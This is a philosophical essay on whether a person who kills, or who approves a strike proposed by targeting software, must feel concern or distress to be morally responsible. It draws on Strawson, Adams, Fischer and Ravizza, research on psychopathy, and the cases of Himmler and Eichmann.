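# Moral Responsibility and the Human Role in Machine-Assisted Lethal Targeting

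## What does it mean to ask whether a killer must feel concern?

Much of the writing on moral responsibility for killing, both in the philosophy of responsibility and in the ethics of war, deals with whom a person may kill, on what grounds, and when the killer deserves blame. A narrower question is whether someone who kills, or who authorises a killing, must feel concern for the victim or distress at the death before others can rightly hold him responsible for it. This question has become practical because armed forces now use software that proposes targets for a person to approve, and some weapons select targets without anyone approving each strike. Governments have not settled how to regulate such weapons. In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, agreed to work for two years on an international instrument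 but gave no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026).

In a hypothetical case, an officer sits at a screen in a headquarters. Software has matched a man's phone and movements to those of an enemy commander, placed him in a particular house, and put the match at the top of her list. An aircraft is overhead, and she has about twenty seconds to decide whether to approve a strike. She reads the entry, finds nothing wrong with it, and approves the strike. The man dies. She opens the next entry and feels nothing about his death, then or later.

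One reader may doubt that an officer this detached can be responsible for a death. Another may hold her fully responsible and think her callous. Others may worry mainly that callous officers approve bad strikes, or feel that the man who was killed deserved more from whoever decided his death. These are separate complaints, and before judging them we need to define their terms, starting with "responsible".

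### Cause, law and blame

In 1968, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart told a story about a sea captain to distinguish the senses of "responsible". As captain, the man was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard, which describes his job. He got drunk every night and lost the ship, but maintained that the winter storms were responsible, which is a claim about causes. A criminal court found him responsible for negligence, and a civil court held him responsible for the loss of life and property. *Hart on Responsibility* sorts the uses into four kinds: role, cause, liability, and the mental capacity to answer for anything at all. The story's last line, which Hippo Reads reprints, adds that the captain is "morally responsible for the deaths of many women and children".

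The officer has a role, since she was assigned to check the list, and her approval helped cause the death. Neither fact shows that she deserves blame. The mechanic who fuelled the aircraft also helped cause the death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the case of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that he had no reason to expect, but whose ignorance may clear him of blame.

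Legal guilt and moral blame can also each occur without the other. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), an article on criminal law, cites the offence of being "found drunk in any highway", of which a man is guilty even if police officers carried him into the street. Someone who carelessly breaks a friend's vase is to blame but has often committed no crime, because many offences require intention, knowledge or recklessness. So neither a conviction nor a finding that the officer's strike was lawful would settle the moral question.

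Moral responsibility here means being a fitting object of praise or blame for an act. Philosophers usually say it requires control and knowledge, and the same article illustrates both conditions with a Ming vase in a friend's hallway. If a running child knocks a visitor into the vase, the visitor has no control over what happens. If the visitor opens a door and hits the vase, they could not have known that the host had just put it there.

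Because the officer has only twenty seconds, the main question about her responsibility is what she knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the example of John, who presses a wall button that starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, so that she falls and breaks her arm. Four kinds of awareness seem, at least at first, to bear on whether John deserves blame: awareness of what he is doing, of its moral significance, of its consequences, and of some alternative. The officer would have to know that her click releases a missile, that a person's death is at stake and that this matters, who is likely to die, and that she may decline. But if John carelessly overlooked a caution sign above the button, most philosophers would not accept his ignorance as an excuse, and an officer who never asked what the software's ranking meant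 would be in much the same position.

Philosophers disagree about whether this awareness has to be conscious at the moment of acting. Some say it does. Others reply that this requirement excuses people who fail to think, such as a babysitter who forgets a child's allergy and serves the wrong food. The same disagreement applies to an officer who knows that houses contain families but does not think of it for twenty seconds.

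A person can also have to answer for something without being to blame for it. A driver who swerves into a parked car to avoid a small boy owes the owner an explanation, and the explanation clears him of blame. It would not clear him if he had swerved to avoid a snail. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* uses this example to separate answerability from liability to blame. The distinction matters for killing in war because many who kill believe they have a good answer. Whether the officer must answer for the death is a separate question from whether her answer is good enough.

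On their face, control and knowledge do not involve feeling. Anyone who thinks a killer must feel something to be responsible has to either add feeling as a third condition or argue that nobody can properly know what a death means without feeling something about it.

### Concern and its neighbours

*Concern* here means giving weight to the lives one's act may end. People show it through attention and deliberation, with or without emotion. A calm officer who asks for one more look at the courtyard, in case there are children in it, is showing concern. *Distress* is painful feeling about killing, before, during or after the act. A gunner who is sick after reading the casualty report feels distress, but he may have checked nothing beforehand.

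Guilt is the fitting feeling for a person at fault, such as the driver in Wojtowicz's *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect* who hits a child while slightly drunk, without his glasses and not watching the road. *Agent-regret* is the philosopher Bernard Williams's term for the regret a person feels over harm he caused, even without fault. Williams's example is a lorry driver, sober and attentive, who runs over a child that darts into the road. A bystander regrets that the child died, while the driver regrets that he killed the child. Sussman (2014), in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, describes the feeling as distress at the bad consequences of acts for which a person is causally but not morally responsible. Wojtowicz also discusses a real woman, under the name Patricia, who killed a motorcyclist when the sun blinded her at the wheel. She lost patience with friends who kept telling her it was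 just an accident, because she wanted them to understand that she had done it.

The officer is unlike either driver. She killed intentionally, not by accident, and if the strike was justified, she was not at fault.

Compassion is concern that a person feels, together with a wish to help. A medic feels it for a wounded enemy whose pain he wants to end. Klimecki and Singer (2015), in *Compassion*, distinguish it from empathic distress, in which seeing someone suffer makes the observer suffer too. In the experiments they review, empathic distress tended to make people withdraw, while compassion, which some psychologists call empathic concern, was associated with more helping. The participants watched others suffer or met someone who needed help, but they were not causing the harm, so the result cannot be assumed to apply to a person who is about to kill. It is still evidence that distress and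 care for others are different feelings.

*Moral injury* is lasting psychological harm from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's own moral beliefs. A soldier may suffer from it if, years later, he still cannot forgive himself for a shot his superiors praised.

### Four claims

The word "must", in the question whether a killer must feel concern, can mean at least four things.

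The question can be about what moral responsibility requires. The *condition claim* is that a person is morally responsible for killing only if he feels, or can feel, concern or distress. The words "or can feel" distinguish the officer, who felt nothing on this occasion but may weep at a friend's funeral, from someone who is unable to care about anyone. P. F. Strawson's essay "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as the source of much recent work, also separates such cases. A person has an excuse when his act, on inspection, showed no ill will. A person is exempt when nobody can reasonably demand regard for others from him at all, as with a small child. Strawson took blame to respond to *quality of will*, the regard or disregard for others that an act expresses.

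An old dispute about what makes someone a responsible agent lies behind the condition claim. Kantians say it is the ability to act on reasons, since a person with no inclination to consider others can still see that he should, and can act on it. Humeans say it is sympathy, shame and similar feelings, without which, they think, reason would move nobody to act morally. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* records the standard complaints that Kantians give too thin an account of feeling in moral life, and that Humeans struggle to explain why moral reasoning should have any hold on a person who feels no concern for others.

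The *duty claim* is that a person who kills, even justifiably, ought to feel distress. It can be true even if the condition claim is false. Suppose a policeman shoots a gunman to save a hostage, then walks off to lunch whistling. An onlooker could consistently find the whistling shameful and still give him full credit for the rescue. Someone could also consistently accept the condition claim and reject the duty claim. A philosopher might hold that a creature incapable of distress is never responsible for anything, yet see nothing wrong with a person who can feel distress but feels none after a justified killing.

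The *restraint claim* is that feeling makes people kill less, or more carefully. This claim is about behaviour, so evidence can support or refute it. It would be false of distressed gunners who fired wildly, though they might still be right to feel distress. If distressed gunners fired less than calm ones, an army would have some reason to prefer them, but this would not show whether the calm gunners are to blame for what they do.

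The *respect claim* holds that the person who dies is entitled to a killer who is able to grasp what the killing takes from him. The officer might satisfy this claim and still fail the duty claim, since she may understand that she is ending a man's life and feel nothing. If a weapon chose its own targets and killed fewer bystanders than any soldier would, someone who wanted soldiers to have feelings only because feelings restrain killing would have no complaint left, but a defender of the respect claim would still object that the weapon cannot grasp what it takes from the person it kills.

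### From sensor to strike

So far "the killer" has meant the officer, which is a simplification. Soldiers call the sequence that ends in a strike the kill chain, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* breaks it into identifying, tracking and engaging a target. With software in the chain, cameras, radar and intercepted calls might supply data. A program would compare the data with patterns and output a candidate target, which may be a vehicle, a building or a person. Somebody would check the candidate against other intelligence, somebody would approve it, and a crew or a guided weapon would carry out the strike. In an advertisement quoted in Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), a defence company promises to turn "data into information, information into decisions, and decisions into actions".

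The developer builds the software and so strongly influences what counts as a match. The analyst interprets the data and supplies context that the program lacks. The operator reviews a proposed target and approves or rejects it, as the officer does in the example. The commander authorises the use of the system and sets its rules, thresholds and tempo. If the officer has twenty seconds rather than twenty minutes, a commander may well have set that limit. She at least sees one man's entry on a screen, whereas the commander may never see any of the entries.

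### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on military technology describe a person's role in a strike by where that person stands relative to a "loop" of decision and action. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, gives the three usual positions. With a human in the loop, the operator decides in real time to use force against a target. With a human on the loop, the operator stands by and can override the weapon. With a human out of the loop, someone programs the mission beforehand, but nobody takes part once the weapon is on its way. The Strategist's *Regulating autonomous weapons* gives the Patriot air-defence system as an example of a human in the loop, because it can select targets by itself but does not fire until a person presses "Confirm".

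The labels are less firm than they look. A pilot who fires an AMRAAM, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, first identifies a hostile aircraft, and the missile then finds it with its own radar. *Principles into Practice* points out that the pilot is in the loop if the loop means the decision to launch, but out of it if the loop means the guidance to the target. The lawyer Brian Cox, cited by DiNapoli (2026) in *The End of the Loop*, remarks that one system can even work in all three ways, depending on the operator's preference. The Conversation's *We need to keep humans in the loop when robots fight wars* usefully separates a policy loop, in which people define the rules that a weapon follows, from a firing loop. Commanders mostly decide in the policy loop, and operators work in the firing loop. An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, would drop the word "loop", arguing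 that it suggests a continuous oversight which even conventional weapons lack. It would refer instead to the human judgement that authorises force before deployment, which shifts attention from the operator to the commander.

The officer's software is a *decision-support system*, which proposes, ranks or describes targets for a person who decides. An *autonomous weapon*, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The American definition, which Devitt quotes, includes weapons that an operator can override, so a weapon with a human on the loop can still be autonomous. Leveringhaus reserves the term for weapons with no operator after launch. The wider definition is more useful here because both kinds of weapon can strike without a person's approval, while the officer's strike requires hers.

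People disagree about whether software that proposes targets is part of a weapon. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons, excludes systems that are not weapon systems, which on a plain reading leaves out software that only recommends targets. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. It also notes that a June 2026 presidential memorandum ordered the directive updated within 90 days.

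In practice, *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendations without adequate checking, can shrink the difference between approving a strike and merely failing to stop one. Autonomous weapons raise the worry of a *responsibility gap*, in which a harm seems to call for blame but no one meets the conditions for it.

Many who fear either outcome ask for *meaningful human control*, which means that people should understand a use of force well enough, and keep enough influence over it, to answer for it. According to the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group Article 36 coined the phrase. States have agreed that humans must remain responsible for decisions on lethal force. But in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini find that even supporters of the demand have not settled what the control should consist of.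 The phrase also leaves open whether an operator who understands a strike and could stop it, but does not care who dies, has the control its supporters want.

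## Is a person who feels nothing when killing still morally responsible?

The officer who approved the strike knew what her click would do and could have declined. She felt nothing when she did it, though she is able to feel. Under nearly every current theory of responsibility, she can fittingly be praised or blamed for the man's death, so it is difficult to defend the claim that responsibility requires feeling something at the time. The weaker claim, that it requires only the ability to feel, is harder to dismiss because philosophers disagree about whether people who seem unable to care about anyone are morally responsible.

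### Indifference as a ground of blame

Strawson started from "reactive attitudes" such as resentment and gratitude, which respond to the good, ill or indifferent will that people show each other. *Attitudes, Reactive* (Mason, 2013) illustrates his idea with a passenger on a crowded bus who steps on someone's toe. The toe hurts equally whether the passenger lost his balance or did it on purpose, but the victim's anger makes sense only in the second case.

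Indifference is the most important of these in cases of killing. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe a stranger who knocks someone over. If he was rushing to help, the victim's resentment will probably fade and may even turn into gratitude. If he was recklessly pushing past to see somebody else, the resentment may soften but is unlikely to disappear, because he gave too little thought to the person in his way, even though he meant no harm.

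The victim of a strike cannot resent being killed, but Strawson also described the indignation that third parties feel on a victim's behalf. According to course notes from the Open University, he thought the same considerations soften both resentment and indignation. The victim's family, or a stranger who reads about the strike, can therefore ask what the victim would have asked.

Unlike "He didn't see you", "He felt nothing" is not an excuse in Strawson's sense, because it doesn't show that the person had proper regard for the victim. People usually say it to condemn him further. It could still support an exemption. The Open University notes divide Strawson's exemptions into temporary ones and those that rest on who or how the agent is, as with an addict. Strawson thought people take an "objective attitude" towards someone exempt and see him as someone to manage or treat. They may fight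 him, but they cannot quarrel with him. The officer's colleagues could certainly quarrel with her, so she does not seem to be exempt.

As the MIT notes point out, Strawson is unclear about how much feeling his demand for goodwill includes, since he usually writes of goodwill but sometimes of regard, affection or esteem. If people owed each other affection, almost every soldier would wrong almost every enemy. Regard is a more plausible demand, and the officer could meet it without emotion by making sure that she has the right man and that no family is in the house with him.

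Later philosophers developed Strawson's remarks into theories of what makes a person blameworthy. T. M. Scanlon holds that an act can deserve blame because it expresses a lack of moral concern. Angela Smith's best-known example is forgetting a close friend's birthday. People don't decide to forget, and they feel nothing in particular when they do, but the friend may fairly object because it suggests the friendship mattered little. *Psychopaths and blame* (Levy, 2014) describes how Nomy Arpaly ranks acts by the reasons behind them. An act has the most moral content when the agent responds to moral reasons. It has less when he disregards moral reasons he is aware of, and least when moral reasons do not register with him at all.

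On a quality-of-will theory, the calm officer who asks for another look at the courtyard and a colleague who approves whatever is at the top of the list are equally responsible, but only the colleague has shown disregard for the people in the house. Many American states even allow a murder conviction for a killing that shows extreme indifference to human life.

### Blame for the feelings themselves

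Adams (1985), in *Involuntary Sins*, goes further and blames people for some states of mind even when they never act on them. His list includes unjust anger, jealousy, contempt, and the lack of a "hearty concern" for other people's welfare. None of these is voluntary in his sense, which is that a person would do the thing right away if, and only if, he fully tried. A person can stand up by trying to, but usually cannot become sorry that way.

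Many philosophers reply that people are responsible for their feelings only if those feelings result from earlier choices. According to *Involuntary Consent*, a study of blame for involuntary acts, those who restrict blame to what is voluntary typically trace culpable ignorance back to something the person earlier did or omitted voluntarily. Adams tests this approach on someone who discovers that he resents a woman who made great sacrifices for him. He may have treated her badly in the past, but he did so because he was already ungrateful. He should have noticed his ingratitude and fought it, but he cared more about thinking well of himself than about the truth. Tracing his ingratitude back to an earlier choice therefore keeps leading to other states of mind that he did not choose.

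Adams also considers a milder position, which he attributes to the philosopher Lawrence Blum. Blum allows moral criticism of feelings and attitudes but reserves blame for what a person could have changed through his will. On this view, one may think poorly of a racist for his feelings without blaming him for them. Adams answers that thinking poorly of someone in this way is already a kind of unspoken blame, though he grants that the dispute may be about more than the word "blame". He agrees that the state should punish only voluntary acts and omissions, but he thinks people sometimes deserve reproach for other things, as in "You don't really feel sorry for what you've done!" Sherman (1999), in *Taking Responsibility for our Emotions*, likewise notes that people may find fault with a hatred that shows through kind behaviour.

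Not every unchosen condition is a fault, and Adams excludes pneumonia, a broken arm and a lack of musical talent. He tentatively proposes that people are responsible for a state of mind about something when they are responding to data rich enough to let them appreciate that thing ethically in a fairly adequate way. Adults' states of mind usually meet this condition, though many of a young child's do not. The philosopher Alan Donagan thought that an officer brought up from childhood in the Hitler Youth might not be culpable for failing to understand his duty to noncombatants. Adams disagrees, because the officer knows that noncombatants are human beings and needs no further data, even if nobody ever told him that they have rights. Adams grants that the officer has a claim to mercy if his education made him what he is, but still considers him blameworthy.

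If Adams is right, a killer cannot clear himself by saying he felt nothing, since he may have to answer for that lack of feeling too. But feeling nothing is not always a fault. Adams allows that a person can be responsible for a state of mind that is not wrong. The question behind the duty claim is whether a justified killer does wrong by feeling nothing.

### A capacity instead of an emotion

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that someone is responsible for an act when the process that produced it was his own and was suitably responsive to reasons. This responsiveness involves two abilities, which Sinnott-Armstrong explains in *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* A person is receptive to reasons if he can recognise that some considerations count for or against an act, and reactive to them if he can regulate his behaviour accordingly.

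Fischer and Ravizza require more of an agent's ability to recognise reasons (receptivity) than of his ability to act on them (reactivity). He must recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern that others can understand. Reactivity requires only that some sufficient reason to do otherwise would have led him to do otherwise. They set this lower standard because they do not want to excuse a person merely for having a weak will.

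To apply this to the officer, we ask what she would have done if the facts had been different. Suppose a child had walked into the courtyard. If she would have seen a reason to reject the strike and rejected it, she is responsible for approving the actual strike, however flat her mood was. If she would have recognised the reason but approved the strike anyway because she wanted to finish her shift, she is still responsible as long as some other reason, such as a general standing behind her, would have stopped her. Her responsibility would be in doubt only if she could not see a child's presence, or any other moral consideration, as a reason at all.

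This theory does not require a person to feel anything at the moment of killing to be responsible. The ability to feel could still matter indirectly, if people need it to recognise moral reasons. A defender of the condition claim therefore needs to show that a person without feelings for others cannot see their deaths as a reason not to kill them.

### Himmler's stomach and Eichmann's squeamishness

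What if a killer does feel distress? The philosopher Jonathan Bennett's 1974 essay *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* is about conflicts between sympathy and bad morality. He uses "sympathy" for every sort of fellow-feeling and calls a morality bad if he deeply disapproves of its principles. His hero is Mark Twain's Huck, who has helped a slave named Jim to run away and believes that this is wrong. Huck feels bound by conscience to turn Jim in, but sympathy prevents him, and he thinks himself weak for it. Bennett does not claim that sympathy is always right, since a mother who keeps her sick, screaming child away from the doctor may also be acting on it.

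Heinrich Himmler commanded the SS and its concentration camps. In a 1943 speech to SS leaders, which a German politician later quoted and Herf (1989) discusses, he told his audience that they had seen the piles of bodies and had remained honourable. Bennett takes the speech to be sincere. On his reading, Himmler had some sympathy for the victims but overrode it for the sake of a wicked morality, and doing so made him physically ill. American Heritage's *A Mild Murderer* (2025) describes the agonising stomach cramps for which he needed his masseur, Felix Kersten.

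Whatever Himmler felt, the murders were no less his and no less wrong. This doesn't refute the condition claim, which is only that feeling is necessary for responsibility, not that it is enough to make someone decent. A killer who feels nothing is a better test. The same German politician read out an eyewitness account of a mass shooting in which one of the murderers sat smoking a cigarette, his machine gun on his knees, while the next group stood at the pit. If responsibility required actual distress, Himmler would be responsible for murder and this gunman would not, which few people would accept. A defender of the claim could reply that responsibility requires only the ability to feel, and that the gunman may have loved his children.

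Bennett may also be too generous to Himmler. Hannah Arendt, who reported on Adolf Eichmann's 1961 trial, thought that Himmler had taught his men to turn their pity on themselves, so that they dwelt on the terrible things they had to watch rather than on what they were doing to others. If so, Himmler's cramps are evidence of distress but not of concern for his victims. Klimecki and Singer's distinction between empathic distress and compassion fits this suggestion.

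Sincerity does not excuse Himmler either. Koonz argues in *The Nazi Conscience* that Nazis experienced their ideology as truth, including the belief that "Not every being with a human face is human." A killer who believes this may feel no conflict. For Adams, believing that some people lack rights is part of contempt for them, so the belief makes the killer more open to reproach.

Philosophers have also disputed the lessons Bennett draws from the novel. A 1975 reply, *Mr Bennett on Huckleberry Finn*, attributes to him the view that when sympathy defeats morality, irrationality defeats reason. Arpaly rejects that description of Huck. In her view, he responds to a real moral reason, Jim's humanity, without recognising it as one. Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, argues that a careful reading of the book, especially its final part, supports neither Bennett nor Arpaly. These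 disagreements do not affect what the Himmler case shows about distress.

Eichmann organised the transport of Jews to the death camps. He told his interrogators that he could not bear the sight of a wound, and he was shaken when he visited places where the killing was done, but he went on scheduling trains. Arendt thought he was thoughtless, meaning that he did not think from any standpoint but his own, but she still agreed that he should hang. Her critics have since described him as a cunning man who pretended to be dull in court. In Crooked Timber's *Dayenu in Reverse* (2014), the political theorist Corey Robin concedes that she may have missed the pretence but thinks that a lying Eichmann would support her thesis of the banality of evil.

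Eichmann is responsible on either reading. If he was lying, he knew what he was doing and hid it. If he was thoughtless, he sent people to their deaths without considering them, which quality-of-will theorists treat as grounds for blame. But Arendt sometimes wrote of his *inability* to think. Taken literally, this would mean he could not consider others, and theories disagree about whether such people are responsible.

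### People who cannot care

Philosophers usually discuss this case in terms of psychopathy, which is also the source of the comparison between autonomous weapons and a sociopathic soldier. Sinnott-Armstrong describes psychopathy as a clinical construct, best known from the Hare Psychopathy Checklist, that includes manipulativeness, impulsivity and a profound lack of empathy, remorse or guilt. Fewer than one person in a hundred meets the usual threshold. Philosophers mostly argue about an idealized figure, a generally rational person who is by nature unable to see other people's pain as a reason not to hurt them. From here on, "the psychopath" means this figure, except where the subject is a study of actual people.

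Several arguments imply that a person who feels nothing when killing is not morally responsible. Baxter, in *Moral Responsibility and the Psychopath*, lists philosophers who hold that psychopaths are not responsible because they lack moral understanding, moral rationality, personhood, or the ability to have full reactive attitudes of their own. Baxter agrees, on grounds close to Fischer and Ravizza's. In an earlier thesis (2017), he argues that a person is not responsible for failing to act on reasons he cannot respond to.

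*Psychopaths and Symmetry* (Talbert, 2021) sets out Gary Watson's middle position, which distinguishes attributability from accountability. An act is attributable to a person if it expresses what he is like, so a psychopath who enjoys causing pain can be called cruel for what he does. Holding someone accountable means addressing moral demands to him, which Watson thinks makes sense only if he is capable of mutual recognition. Because the psychopath lacks this capacity, his victims may call him cruel but have no basis for resentment.

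David Shoemaker argues that psychopaths' emotional deficiency makes them insensitive to moral reasons, and that they therefore lack moral responsibility. "Insensitive" could mean that they fail to notice that a victim's suffering matters, or that they notice and are not moved. The argument is strongest if they fail to notice. If they notice and do not care, they resemble ordinary callous people, whom we do not excuse.

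Levy tries to avoid the question of what psychopaths know by arguing that even if they know the rules, their acts lack the kind of content that deserves full blame. If an anthropologist living in a foreign community knows its rules but does not regard them as binding, she does not defy morality as she sees it when she breaks one. Levy says the psychopath relates to every rule against causing distress in this way. In a slave-owning society, he might break the local rule that everyone must help to hunt down a runaway, and nobody would see moral significance in that. His own view of the situation is the same when he breaks a good rule.

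Levy's other argument concerns killing directly. He says killing a person is so bad partly because it cuts off plans and projects that give shape to a life. To intend that harm, the killer has to understand what it is to have such a life. Levy cites evidence that some psychopaths have trouble with "mental time travel", the ability to relive one's past and imagine one's future from the inside. One prisoner planned to become a chef, a surgeon, a pilot and an architect, but had no qualifications for any of them. Another said he felt no worse about the people he had harmed than about squashing a bug. If people like this do not grasp what a human future is, in Levy's view they cannot intend to take one away.

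Levy says that this argument may apply only to lower-functioning psychopaths, since others carry out long plans successfully. The argument also needs a restriction to avoid excusing killers who believe that their victims are subhuman, since they might likewise fail to intend the harm that only a person can suffer. Levy holds that mistaking a person for a non-person reduces the moral content of the killing only if the mistake is not culpable, so he needs an account of which mistakes are culpable. Adams's account condemns the officer from the Hitler Youth, and it might also condemn the psychopath. Adams writes that if a person really is incapable of gratitude, saying so is already an ethical indictment. His test is whether the data permit an adequate appreciation of the victim, but he does not make clear whether they must permit it for anyone at all or for someone with this person's mind.

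Talbert, who sides with Scanlon and Smith, argues that psychopaths can deserve full blame. A psychopath who robs a shop because he wants beer can weigh reasons and guide his behaviour by them. When he injures the shopkeeper, he treats the man's pain as no reason to stop. He may be unable to put this judgement in moral terms, but it matters morally to the shopkeeper, who can reasonably resent it.

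Watson devised a creature called Psychlops to test this kind of argument. Psychlops can judge that something is tasty and that tastiness counts in favour of eating it, but it can make no other practical judgements. If it eats a person, its behaviour implies that the person's death does not matter, but Psychlops is too simple to be malicious. Talbert accepts this but replies that human psychopaths are very different. They live with others as colleagues and relatives, reflect on what they do, and can oppose someone's interests precisely because they are that person's interests.

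Dana Nelkin is not persuaded, because she thinks the psychopath shows only a lack of respect, which falls short of disrespect. In her example, a psychopath enjoys watching other people have fun, and so gives them pleasure. He is not kind, because he does nothing for their sake. Nelkin infers that the ordinary psychopath is not cruel either, however much he enjoys causing pain. Talbert answers that people might reasonably feel something close to gratitude towards the pleasant psychopath. When a stranger does someone a favour and says "it was my pleasure", the person he helped does not stop appreciating the favour on learning that this is true. Even if resentment in the strict sense fits only people with moral understanding, Talbert thinks a very similar emotion will fit the psychopath.

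His more damaging objection is to Nelkin's claim that insensitivity becomes contempt when the person also has a general capacity for moral understanding. Suppose two people injure someone for gain without considering the victim's claims. One is a psychopath, and the other could have recognised those claims but did not use that capacity. The second person did not knowingly reject any moral claim, because it never occurred to him that there was one. If contempt requires a person to understand a claim and dismiss it, Nelkin has to excuse many ordinary thoughtless wrongdoers along with the psychopath, including the officer who never thought about who was in the house.

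Watson's position suggests another way to defend the capacity requirement. Its defenders can say that the unused capacity is what makes it fair to demand something of a person, whether or not it adds anything to the content of his act. It is reasonable to complain that the officer did not think about the family, because she could have. Making the same complaint to someone who could never have seen the point would be like complaining to a colour-blind man that he missed the red light on a panel. This reply seems right about complaints that ask the offender to understand. But it does not show that all blame asks for understanding, and Talbert can still say that a victim's resentment makes sense without any hope of an answer.

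Patricia Greenspan takes a less extreme position than Talbert. She argues that psychopaths can still be responsible in Strawson's sense, as fitting objects of some reactive attitudes, though less so than normal agents. She reasons that responsibility comes in degrees, so an emotional impairment can reduce it without removing it. On this view, a killer who was incapable of caring might deserve less blame than the officer but still deserve a good deal.

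### What psychopaths understand

All the arguments for excusing psychopaths rest to some extent on what psychopaths understand, which psychologists have tried to measure. The classic test asks whether an act would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it. Levy reports that even three-year-olds tend to say that talking in class is fine if the teacher permits it, but that hitting is still wrong. In the 1990s the psychologist James Blair gave the test to a small group of imprisoned psychopaths, who did not make this distinction. They tended to say that every act was wrong, even if an authority allowed it. Blair suggested that they wanted to appear reformed so they would be released earlier. Others have pointed out that the answers fit the opposite conclusion equally well, that psychopaths regard every rule as a moral one.

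In 2012, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl tried to remove prisoners' incentive to impress by telling them that exactly half the acts on a list were wrong regardless of the rules and asking them to say which. Psychopaths did as well as the other prisoners, and the researchers concluded that psychopaths' moral knowledge was intact. Levy objects that the prisoners had to predict what most people consider wrong, which an anthropologist could do for rules she does not accept. Intelligence explained 54 per cent of the variation in prisoners' answers in the study, and those with higher scores on the emotional part of the psychopathy scale did worse.

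The test itself is also open to doubt. In *Psychopathy, Responsibility, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Shoemaker (2011) argues that the distinction behind it cannot support the conclusions theorists have drawn about psychopaths' responsibility. Permission sometimes makes a moral difference, as when a boxer agrees to be punched. Other studies that Levy reviews found that psychopaths scored low on moral concern about harm and fairness but normal or nearly normal on authority, loyalty and purity. Soldiers with such scores might care about obeying orders and standing by their comrades but care little about the people they shoot.

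Sinnott-Armstrong and his collaborators have since used a test that prisoners cannot easily fake. They flashed words such as "murder" and measured whether these made a negative response more likely within the next second. The words had this effect on prisoners low in psychopathy. On prisoners high in psychopathy, words for moral wrongs had much less effect or none, although unpleasant words with no moral meaning still had an effect. Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that psychopaths can state moral rules but do not appreciate them. He thinks courts should find them not guilty by reason of insanity, or on a similar ground, and confine them securely.

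The conclusion drawn from this finding depends on a further assumption, that appreciating a wrong involves an automatic negative reaction to it. An experienced homicide detective may no longer react to the word "murder" and still understand what is wrong with murdering someone. The finding shows that something usually present in moral judgement is weak or missing in these prisoners. Fischer and Ravizza's theory, however, would excuse them only if they could not see a death as a reason against killing, and the finding does not establish that.

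Reviewers of the wider literature also disagree. Jalava and Griffiths concluded in 2017 that the data were too inconsistent to judge yet whether psychopaths are responsible. Others have thought the evidence good enough to support partial responsibility. Because psychopathic traits come in degrees, a conclusion about the idealized psychopath philosophers discuss may not apply to any particular prisoner, let alone to a soldier who merely seems cold.

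Even a well-supported excuse for psychopaths might not show that the condition claim is true. *Responsibility status of the psychopath*, an article on moral reasoning and self-governance, treats their failure at moral reasoning as a sign of wider defects in rationality. If that is right, psychopaths are exempt because they reason poorly, and their missing feelings are another symptom of those defects. Levy concedes that people may be able to learn what morality requires without empathy. The condition claim holds only if nobody can really understand why another's death matters that way, and neither the experiments nor the arguments have established this. A man who felt nothing for others but had come to see their deaths as reasons not to kill, and who could act on those reasons, would be responsible on all the main theories.

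### People who trained themselves not to feel

Some soldiers once felt a great deal when they killed and then taught themselves to stop. Whether this changes their responsibility depends on whether they lost only their distress or also their concern for the people they might kill. A surgeon learns not to flinch when he cuts, but he cares about the patient as much as before. A sniper may likewise lose his distress and still refuse a shot when he is unsure who is in his sights. Because he still cares about whom he kills, and can recognise reasons and act on them, he is as responsible as a soldier who trembles.

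Suppose instead that the training took away the sniper's concern, so that he now sees only shapes to hit. On Talbert's view, his history makes no difference to the blame he deserves, because he treats people's deaths as no reason to hold his fire. Levy's argument does not excuse him either, because unlike the psychopath, he once understood what killing takes from a person and may still be able to recall it.

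For Fischer and Ravizza, the answer depends on how deeply the training affected the sniper. If he would still recognise a reason to hold his fire when a child walked past, he is responsible in the ordinary way. If he no longer could, they would have to trace his responsibility to an earlier time, as they do for a driver too drunk to steer. Hart's sea captain is to blame for the wreck even if he was too drunk to control the ship when the storm came, because he was sober when he started drinking. Similarly, a man who dulls his conscience so that he can kill without hesitation remains answerable for the killings he could foresee.

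The condition claim depends on this backward look even more than Fischer and Ravizza's account does. Without it, a killer who destroyed his own ability to feel would escape blame for everyone he killed afterwards, and an army could give all its recruits the same immunity. A defender can avoid this result by blaming the killer for his earlier choice, but many recruits made no such choice. An eighteen-year-old who did the drills he was given, alongside friends doing the same, may have had no idea how the drills would change him. If he later kills without a thought for who dies, his part in his own training looks too small a fault to account for the blame people would think he deserves.

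Adams noticed this mismatch in civilian life. He writes that the careless choices that leave a man embittered and full of racist resentment may be much less blameworthy than the resentment itself. He would therefore blame the hardened soldier for his present indifference without needing to find when he chose it. He would also say, as he did of the officer from the Hitler Youth, that the soldier has a particular claim to mercy if others made him what he is.

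## Ought a person who kills justifiably to feel distress?

Most people would think less of a policeman who shot a gunman and then went off to lunch whistling, even if he was right to shoot. The duty claim, that even a justified killer ought to feel distress, is one way to explain that reaction.

Those who think a person who kills justifiably ought to feel distress disagree about which feeling he ought to have. Some say guilt, which includes the belief that one has done wrong, and others say only regret. Other arguments support only sober recognition, in which he understands that he has ended a life and treats this as serious, whether or not he feels distress.

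Nobody can feel distress on command, so the word "ought" also needs explaining. Adams answered that people can be at fault for states of mind they did not choose. A milder reading takes "ought" as in "he ought to be sad at his mother's funeral", which describes what a decent son would feel without instructing anyone to feel it.

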